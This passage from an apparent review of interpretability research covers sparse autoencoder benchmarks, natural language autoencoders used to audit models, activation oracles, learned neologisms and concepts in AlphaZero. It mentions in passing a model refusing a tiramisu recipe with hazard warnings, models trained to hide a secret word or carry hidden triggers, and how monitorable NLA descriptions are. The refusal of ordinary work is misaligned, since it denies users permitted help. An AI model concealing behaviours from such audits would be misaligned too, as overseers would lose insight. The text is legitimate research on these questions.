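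Explainers also make this kind of mistake with latents that follow much simpler rules. Heap and colleagues show a latent whose strongest examples all contain the fragment "lat", in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The explainer described it as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives found in various contexts. For another latent, the active token in every example shown was "Stark", as in Tony Stark, but the explainer described people or entities with authority over something.

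### Benchmarks built from human concepts

Other evaluations avoid free-text descriptions by starting from concepts with known answers. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on networks that had learned from records of chess and Othello games, then measured how well the latents captured facts such as "there is a knight on F3". Board games suit this approach because these facts can be computed exactly. But the benchmark must also state the facts in the form the network uses. If a benchmark for Othello listed only black and white discs, it could penalise an autoencoder for correctly finding "mine" and "yours".

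SAEBench is broader, with eight measures and a set of more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs.

| Measure | What the autoencoder should allow | Concepts chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replacing activations with reconstructions without harming the network's predictions | None |
| Automated interpretability | Predicting a latent's activity from a description | None, but the latent must be describable |
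| Sparse probing | Detecting a concept with one or a few latents | Sentiment and others |
| Feature absorption | Detecting a word's first letter without unexplained gaps | Letters |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact about a city without changing others | Countries, languages and others |
| Unlearning | Suppressing knowledge of one subject | Biology |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier | Gender, profession and others |
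| Targeted probe perturbation | Disrupting one class without affecting the rest | The classes in a labelled dataset |

Six of the eight measures use concepts that people specified beforehand, and a seventh needs a description. Only the eighth, loss recovered, gives an autoencoder credit for an unnamed feature. The other measures still catch real faults. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may miss an apparently arbitrary 5% of them because more specific latents activate instead. That would mislead anyone who relied on the latent, whatever their view of human concepts.

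Different measures can also favour different autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues found that the "Matryoshka" design did slightly worse than others on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity, but much better at separating concepts. A researcher who chooses it gets cleaner versions of the listed concepts but may lose a little of everything else. Whether that is a good trade depends on what is lost, which these scores don't measure.

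*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as alignment with human concepts. The researchers trained autoencoders on image models and compared the latents with 312 labelled attributes of birds, such as bill shape, and with 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. For each attribute, they searched for a latent, or a combination of up to three, that was active on photographs showing that attribute. They also edited photographs to change one thing, perhaps turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected.

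Both tests clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones, which several existing measures failed to do. This is good evidence that autoencoders can find human concepts. However, the matching score is an average over the labelled attributes, so a latent that matches none of them has no direct effect on it. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size because larger ones often responded less reliably to the edits. That advice makes sense for finding latents for known attributes, but could be wrong for finding anything else.

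Some failures in their examples come from the labels. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" picked out four birds with orange plumage, but three counted as mistakes because they were orange underneath. The latents apparently responded to orange plumage anywhere on the bird, which is a simpler concept than the labeled attribute.

### High scores where the network has learned nothing

The random-weights test for heat maps has a counterpart for autoencoders. Heap and colleagues took the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They trained autoencoders on both the original and randomized models and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by fuzzing. As a control, they also gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word looked different every time it appeared.

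Scores for the control were close to chance. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, although the randomised versions did relatively badly in small models. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find readable latents for single words such as "papers" or "trainers" even though the network has learned nothing.

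Heap and colleagues could tell the trained models from the randomised ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models and stayed lower in the randomised ones. Some latents in the trained models had a wide spread and a high score, so they responded to many different words that fitted one description. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have found what trained models learn. They do not conclude that autoencoders miss it.

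Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. One version kept the dictionary's directions at random values. Another fixed the weights that determine what activates each latent. A "soft" version let the directions move, but kept their similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher, where 1 means the same direction. On the small language model Gemma-2-2B, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 at detecting listed concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 at editing facts, compared with 0.72.

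In the soft version, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated, meaningful direction, so the latents could have learned quite a lot. Even so, this version severely restricts what the autoencoder can learn, and the scores barely reflect that.

Chen found that the test excerpts can reveal the correct answer without the description. Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions and scores for latents, centres most of its positive excerpts on the token where the latent is strongest. In fuzzing, the middle token is therefore almost always marked in positive examples and almost never in negative ones. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gave 97.9% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had acted as judges.

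Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. With the marks on the negative examples placed at random instead, the rule was 88.0% accurate, and its advantage could be due to chance. The judges also showed little sign of using the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. On excerpts without this clue, the descriptions clearly helped. One judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true strengths when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. Descriptions therefore contain information about when latents are active, but a figure such as 84% means little without the score of a rule that ignores the description.

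A latent with a high score may also fail to activate on text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model examples that activated a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People rated 79% of a sample of the texts that did not activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did. Someone relying on such a latent to detect harmful requests would miss many of them.

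### Readable latents and useful ones

If a latent's description is right, strengthening the latent should change the network's output to match. Researchers strengthen a latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, a method called steering. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the best way to get to a shop down the street. Claude normally answers "Walk", but when they set the transport latent to five times its maximum, it suggested walking across the bridge.

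Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more readable autoencoders are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated the steered text on whether it expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between readability and steering was 0.298, which means that the more readable of two autoencoders steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

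The correlation between readability and steering performance was 0.54 for autoencoders with about 50 active latents and −0.22 for those with about 520, though the negative figure could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much strengthening them changed the network's confidence in its most likely next words. This improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with readability fell to about zero.

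Readability is therefore a weak guide to which latents affect the output most. The experiment can't reveal non-human features, however, because part of the steering score depends on whether the text expresses a described concept. A latent that changed the output in an effective but unfamiliar way would probably score low.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with openly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. Basic extraction and steering worked, but the effects of steering were fragile, varying with layer, strength and context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The paper recommends putting less emphasis on interpretable internals and more on reliably predicting and controlling what the model does. Its results are a reason not to trust a readable label, even one that names an ordinary concept.

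### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained. The unexplained part is an obvious place to look for non-human features, but it might also be noise or a result of how autoencoders work.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't seem to be mostly random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a weighted sum of the original activations could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of its size. Larger and smaller autoencoders also mostly did poorly on the same passages of text. A larger autoencoder of the same kind may therefore miss the same information.

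The method itself can still cause a systematic error. Suppose the activation contains a single feature of strength 3, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. Training then minimises (3 − f)² + λ·f, where f is the latent's activation and λ·f is the sparsity penalty. With λ = 1, the best value of f is 2.5, so the penalty alone causes a predictable error of 0.5. Not all autoencoders use this penalty, but most make some compromise to keep few latents active. A dictionary of separate directions may also not neatly capture a feature that needs several directions, like the circles that language models use for numbers.

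Rare features probably account for some of the error too. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave four designs of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The features were random directions with no meaning, so human preference did not affect the result. Autoencoders would miss rare non-human features along with rare human ones.

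The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can affect the network more than the usual scores suggest, whether or not people could interpret that part. To compute one such score, the loss recovered, researchers replace the activations with reconstructions and measure how much worse the network's predictions become, compared with replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose the network's average loss is 3.0 with its own activations, 3.3 with reconstructions and 10 with zeros. The loss recovered is (10 − 3.3)/(10 − 3.0), or 96%. But with the usual logarithmic loss, an increase of 0.3 means that the network typically gives the correct next token about 26% less probability.

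### Latents that are active almost everywhere

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens. They are hard to interpret from examples because the examples have little in common, and researchers have often suspected that they are artifacts of training. Removing them to clean up a dictionary would therefore have seemed reasonable.

Sun and Stolfo (2025) tested this suspicion in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions these latents covered from the activations and trained new autoencoders on what remained. If training itself created such latents, new ones should have appeared, but few did. Many of the original latents came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. This makes sense if the network has a quantity that can rise or fall, since a latent's strength can't be negative and it would therefore take two latents to represent both directions.

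Sun and Stolfo also identified what many of them do. Some track a token's position in the text, some affect how certain the network is about the next token, and some favour outputs that begin with a particular letter. These are real features, and a readability filter could have discarded them. Most are not very strange once described, although nobody would guess "adjusts the network's certainty" from a list of excerpts. Another group mainly reconstructs the directions in which activations vary most, which may be a convenient summary of the data rather than a single feature.

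### Latents nobody can label

Latents lack a good description for different reasons, and many lack one because training failed. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, about 65% of latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a label would have nothing to describe. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of these inactive latents.

Other latents just have bad labels. Tian and colleagues looked at latents that responded reliably to similar new texts but had low interpretability scores, and most seemed understandable on inspection. They attribute the low scores to noise in the automated scoring. They also found that adding the automatic descriptions to the examples made the newly written texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Their test would do no better with the invented latent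 for sentence lengths, because a language model that hadn't noticed the rule could not write texts that followed it.

Klotz and colleagues hypothesize that some of their unmatched latents capture low-level or background properties that matter to the image model but that no attribute describes. An unmatched latent could equally be half of a familiar concept, or respond to something ordinary that nobody had labelled, as with the orange birds.

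The latents that people have explained after a closer look have mostly turned out to be ordinary. This is weak evidence about the rest, because latents that people cannot understand would stay unexplained however closely they looked. It would help to test unlabelled latents with methods that need no label, such as two that Bricken and colleagues applied to the Arabic latent. They trained a second network from a different random start and found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic latent's. They also removed the Arabic latent's contribution and measured the effect on the network's predictions. If an unlabelled latent recurred in other networks and removing it changed their predictions, noise would be an unlikely explanation.

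### Proteins and genomes

Protein and genome models learn from sequences that people did not write, and biologists have annotated only part of what those sequences do. A latent that matches no annotation is therefore more interesting than it would be in a model of English, but also harder to judge.

Suppose a latent is active on the same stretch of many proteins, and no database mentions that stretch. The latent might mark an undiscovered functional site. But related proteins share stretches of sequence because of common ancestry, so it might only identify a family. It might also be a fragment of a known site that the autoencoder has split. Comparing distantly related species would help to separate these explanations, as would altering the stretch in a laboratory and measuring what the protein does. If the site proved to be real, biologists could name it and teach it to students, so the latent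 would have been a feature that people had not yet learned, with no sign that they couldn't.

### Searching for unknown concepts

*Position* (2025) argues that autoencoders may be better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. When the concept is an input to the task, because a researcher already knows it and wants to detect it or steer with it, simpler methods often do better. When the concept is the output, as when a researcher wants to know which concepts bias a model's answers or predict a patient's health, an autoencoder can supply candidates. The paper argues that autoencoders' disappointing results come from the first kind of task and their recent successes from the second.

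This is a good reason to keep using autoencoders despite their poor results on some benchmarks. But an "unknown" concept here is mainly one that nobody had thought to look for, and people may recognise it as soon as they see it. A search that drops latents with low interpretability scores will find only concepts like these.

To avoid overlooking features that match no human concept, researchers could rank latents by their effect on the network before labeling them. Wang and colleagues' selection method already ranks latents without using their labels. The top-ranked latents might still be hard to describe, and so might parts of the activations that newer methods translate into English without a dictionary of latents.

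## Translating activations into English

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations, but someone still has to label them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced this dictionary of directions with ordinary English, so the output is already a description. They developed the method at Anthropic, which uses it to audit models before release. The descriptions have to use human words, but training does not reward them for matching any list of human concepts.

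### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) contains two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it, z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error:

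L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. Training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

The fraction of variance explained compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

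FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for three Claude models. Their FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

### Where human concepts come in

The loss does not require readable text, so the verbaliser could write gibberish as long as the reconstructor could decode it. In early experiments without the initial training, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose.

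Two additions keep the text readable. Before the joint training, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises snippets of text by listing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Its instructions suggest kinds of feature, such as genre, tone, unfinished grammar and the direction of an argument. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During the joint training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting from its initial style.

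Claude Opus 4.5 has no access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions deliberately lead "the witness" and introduce unknown biases.

Human concepts therefore enter mainly through the starting point and the penalty rather than the score. This is better than choosing descriptions because they sound right, but the starting point can have a lasting effect. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their descriptions differed in plausibility. A good reconstruction evidently does not identify one correct description.

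### What the missing variance could contain

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 0.2 to 0.4 of the variance unexplained, and some of that could be non-human content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may hold information in a form it cannot express in language, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it. But the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much non-human content there is.

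Part of the gap comes from unfinished training, because the FVE was still rising slowly with more steps. Another part may be ordinary detail that does not fit in a few paragraphs. The penalty for changing style may also rule out some efficient descriptions.

The loss can even fail to reward a true and useful statement. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four directions is zero, and every guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2. If the verbaliser writes "horizontal", that rules out two of the directions, but the average of left and right is also zero, so every guess of length 1 still has an average squared error of 2. The word therefore doesn't lower the loss, although people understand it perfectly well.

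More training can also remove useful content. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on the small language model Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 of 500 training rounds, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction had displaced this information.

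Even for the part of an activation that an NLA explains, the explanation may not describe what the network computed. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs. A verbaliser could therefore get much of its score by repeating recent words.

### Fluent text with false details

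NLA descriptions often contain invented details, or confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a passage's theme were more often true than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims.

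Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for openly available models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. Yet the descriptions contained enough information about the passage for a language model that saw nothing else to pick its true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. An accurate claim about a word the original model was planning to write could count as unsupported because the word was not yet in the text, so the 76% to 93% range is not an error rate for claims about the network's computation.

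It is unclear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96).

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to compare different descriptions of the same activation. The correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions that differed from it by one false claim, it won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than guessing. Denamganaï had to treat the autoencoder's own text as the correct description, and such text often contains errors, which may partly explain the lower figure.

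Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the NLAs' descriptions by having another language model reward statements it could verify against the text and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Doing it only in a short final phase worked better and made the verifiable claims more accurate. But claims about the model's inner state received no reward, because the judging model could not check them. Since the descriptions have limited space, this reward encourages statements about the text over attempts to describe the computation. The NLAs also became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

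Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, advises reading descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other means. This is sensible given how much of the descriptions is made up, but it could also lead readers to dismiss an odd, isolated phrase that was the verbaliser's closest description of something unfamiliar.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

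Editing a description and checking how this affects the model is a stronger test than reading the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally rhymed with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote anything, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
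2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other.
3. They added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation at the line break, and let it finish the couplet.

When the change was strong enough, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

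The experiment shows that the description reflected something that affects the rhyme, although the edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. It does not show that the reconstruction captured the whole plan. Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, instead of adding the difference. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier researchers had located the plan.

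### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the hidden instructions given to a chatbot, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from.

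The researchers could mark every answer because they already had the text, the labels or the instructions. Human standards apply more directly here than in an NLA, because someone has to think of the questions and the oracle learns from ones that people can already answer. The prediction task is a partial exception because nobody has to choose a concept for it. Including it improved performance on most of the tests.

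Oracles can go somewhat beyond their training. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The team also trained models on facts about fictional people, then gave those models only a person's name. On open models, the oracle supplied a fact such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model with no oracle training.

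The second test matters because an oracle can often get an answer from the surrounding text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct that text from the activations and answer from it. This would not work here, because the fictional person's favourite food was not in the passage.

Oracles also guess, and Karvonen and colleagues found that they often gave wrong answers without indicating when they were unsure. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that it is hard to separate what the activations contain from what the answering model already knows. The question makes this harder by suggesting an answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains, whereas an NLA would have to mention Russian without being prompted.

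### Human motives for unfamiliar computation

NLAs and activation oracles are language models that learned to describe behaviour from human writing, which is full of beliefs, fears and intentions. These tools might describe a network as wanting to please the user or hide a mistake even if it was doing something quite different. The description could help predict the network's behaviour and still be wrong about its cause.

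Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction would not correct this. In their example, an activation is associated with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the motive could be false without affecting the score. If the motive does affect the score, it does so because its wording moves the reconstruction closer to the activation, and a false motive could do that too.

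An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how hard such questions are to settle. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The NLA's description mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no odd number, so the steering did more than promote a word from the edit.

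They took the result as evidence that the NLA had found the model's belief about what would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but point out that it could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. All of these would respond to the edit in the same way.

Telling the rival descriptions apart requires an experiment for which they predict different results. Researchers could, for example, make the same edit and then ask the model which numbers the formula rewards. A changed belief should affect that answer too, but a mere tendency to produce odd numbers should not. Researchers could also start an NLA from summaries that never mention motives. If it reconstructed the activations and predicted the effects of interventions as well as the original did, the motives in the original descriptions would probably be a matter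 of style.

Descriptions of a model's real reasons should also help people predict when its behaviour will change. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This weakens the case for reading the descriptions as motives. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, in which case even a perfect description of them would not help.

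### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues, who proposed giving the sentiment unit a new name, want to add words to the language instead of translating every machine concept into existing ones. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary English might capture any such concept, but people could not easily use a paragraph-long description in conversation, or combine it with other words as they combine "house" with "boat".

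*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for teaching a language model a new word, or neologism, from examples. Every word in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input. The researchers add one embedding for the new word and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They tested the method on the small language model Gemma-3-4B.

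1. They added a request such as "Give me a ~word answer" to 700 questions, where ~word stands for the new word.
2. They paired each request with a response that showed the concept, such as a one-sentence answer, and with the model's usual response.
3. They adjusted the new embedding to make the first response more likely and to favour it over the second.
4. They asked the model for synonyms of the new word, or put twelve questions to it about what such answers are like. A second model condensed the answers to these questions into a definition.
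5. They replaced the new word in the request with the synonym or definition, and measured whether the responses changed in the same way.

Their score for the last step is the share of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples that the replacement closes:

share = (score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
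|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions worked surprisingly well, given that nobody had trained the model to define the words. But a definition can produce the right behaviour without giving the right meaning. The definition for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters. Following those instructions will produce wrong answers, but few people would accept them as a definition of "wrong".

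### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment with one-sentence answers, the model listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word. The researchers first thought this was a mistake, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. The word also shortened answers from Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

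Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms" because they change a model's behaviour in ways people would not expect from their meaning. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that "lack" produced a terser tone than an explicit request for a single sentence, so it described the new word better than the obvious English phrase did.

The example is striking, but brevity is a human concept. The link between the concept and the word is unfamiliar, though it can be partly explained, since a short answer lacks most of what a long one contains. The effect on Gemini is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Google made both models and they may have learned the link from similar data.

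Some of the other synonyms may come from the words the embeddings started from. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for flattery started from "single", and its synonyms included "unmatched" and "unique". These words changed the model's behaviour somewhat, but they are poor evidence about how the model understands brevity or flattery.

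Machine-only synonyms would be a serious problem in an NLA because a description could look like ordinary English while the reconstructor decoded some of its words differently. Paraphrasing should remove these private meanings and make reconstruction worse if it depends on them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Denamganaï had an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions, and the loss was 2.1% of what it would have been with a description of a different activation. For now, NLA descriptions seem to work mostly through their ordinary meaning.

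### Tests on concepts that people lack

Most tests of these methods use concepts that people already have, because someone needs to know the right answer. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, found that Qwen3-8B could usually predict an author's age or native language, or a book's historical period, more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions revealed information that was missing from the model's direct answers, but all three attributes are ordinary human categories.

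Two experiments with neologisms come closer. In the first, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score its own responses, then trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When prompts used the new word in place of "good", responses scored 3.8 on average with "extremely" before it and 3.2 with "extremely not". When asked for a tiramisu recipe with the "extremely not" wording, the model refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring responses, so people could learn something about the model's standards from the word, although the difference in scores is modest.

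The second experiment used the concept of a response that is more probable under Gemini than a reference response. The concept has an exact definition, but nobody can recognise such responses by reading them. Gemma produced them 66.7% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28.1% when given five examples in the prompt instead. This shows that a word can give people some control over a property they cannot perceive, but not that they understand the property any better. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody yet knows when a model can define a word it has learned.

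None of these studies tests whether an NLA can describe an unfamiliar rule. Researchers could test this by training a model to use a rule they had invented, such as the earlier one that compared a word's position with the length of the previous sentence. They would know the right answer even though people have no ready concept for it. If the NLA described the rule, or at least indicated that something was there, that would be good evidence that the method can go beyond familiar ideas. If it reconstructed the activation well while describing "words about money", the objection about familiar substitutes would be much stronger. Even if a concept can't be put into words, people may still be able to learn it from examples, as chess grandmasters have done.

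## What chess and Go networks know that experts do not

Chess and Go are good places to look for features that networks have and people lack. The best programs play far better than any person, and people can check an odd-looking move by playing on. Some programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, also learned only by playing against themselves, so they could not have copied their concepts from human games.

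AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network estimates who will win and gives each possible move a probability. The search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested the network for concepts that chess players already use. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions using a hand-written formula with separate terms for king safety, threats and so on. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained linear probes for every concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, mostly on about 100,000 positions from human games.

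From the trained network's tenth layer onwards, the probes could predict more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. They could also detect checkmate threats by the opponent, more accurately in later layers, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a similar finding for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the number of pieces on each side, the weight of each piece settled near its conventional value.

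Some of the probes' errors have a plausible explanation. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture like this because its search will account for it. AlphaZero's search works differently, so it is more useful for its network to register the capture.

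These results are good evidence that a network can develop human concepts without human examples, but they provide much less evidence about what else it developed. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes could overlook anything missing from their list of concepts, so they also tried a method that needs no list. For each of the network's 20 layers, it rewrites the 256 activations at each square of the board as a sum of 36 recurring patterns, giving 720 patterns in total. One pattern in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

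Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. They might represent something too complex to understand without tracing it back through earlier layers. But 36 might also be the wrong number of patterns to look for, or the activations stored at a square might not be about that square. An unexplained pattern is therefore only a candidate for a non-human feature.

### Finding the idea behind a line of play

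Schut and colleagues used a five-step search to look for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have. They assumed that some concept leads the program to choose one line of play over another, and that this concept is a direction in the network's activations.

1. Choose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. The reason for the difference is probably something the program learned late in its training.
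2. Run the search from each position. Record the line of play that AlphaZero chose and some worse lines that it considered.
3. Run the positions along these lines through the network and record the activations at one layer.
4. Look for a direction v that satisfies v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a worse one. If the plan works by preventing something, reverse the inequality.
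5. Among the directions that satisfy these conditions, choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This usually makes most of the entries zero.

Suppose a layer has three activations. At the first step they are (3, 2, 5) in the chosen line and (1, 2, 4) in a worse one. At the second step they are (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 3). Subtracting the worse line from the chosen one gives (2, 0, 1) and (2, −2, −1), so only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps. Suppose also that v·z⁺ must exceed v·z⁻ by at least 1, which rules out the trivial solution of all zeros. The smallest solution is then v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation.

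Many directions would fit a single pair of lines of play by accident because there are thousands of activations. Schut and colleagues therefore added conditions by also using worse lines that branch off later from the chosen one.

The search uses no human labels, but the researchers used labels to check the method. For concepts such as the presence of a particular piece, the directions satisfied 99% of the conditions on new positions at layer 19, the last layer before the network splits to produce its two outputs. For the concepts in Stockfish's formula, the figure was 76%. The researchers also strengthened the directions for themes from a collection of strategy puzzles, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes. Because the method can find concepts that people know, it is more credible when it returns unfamiliar ones.

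### Filters for teachability and novelty

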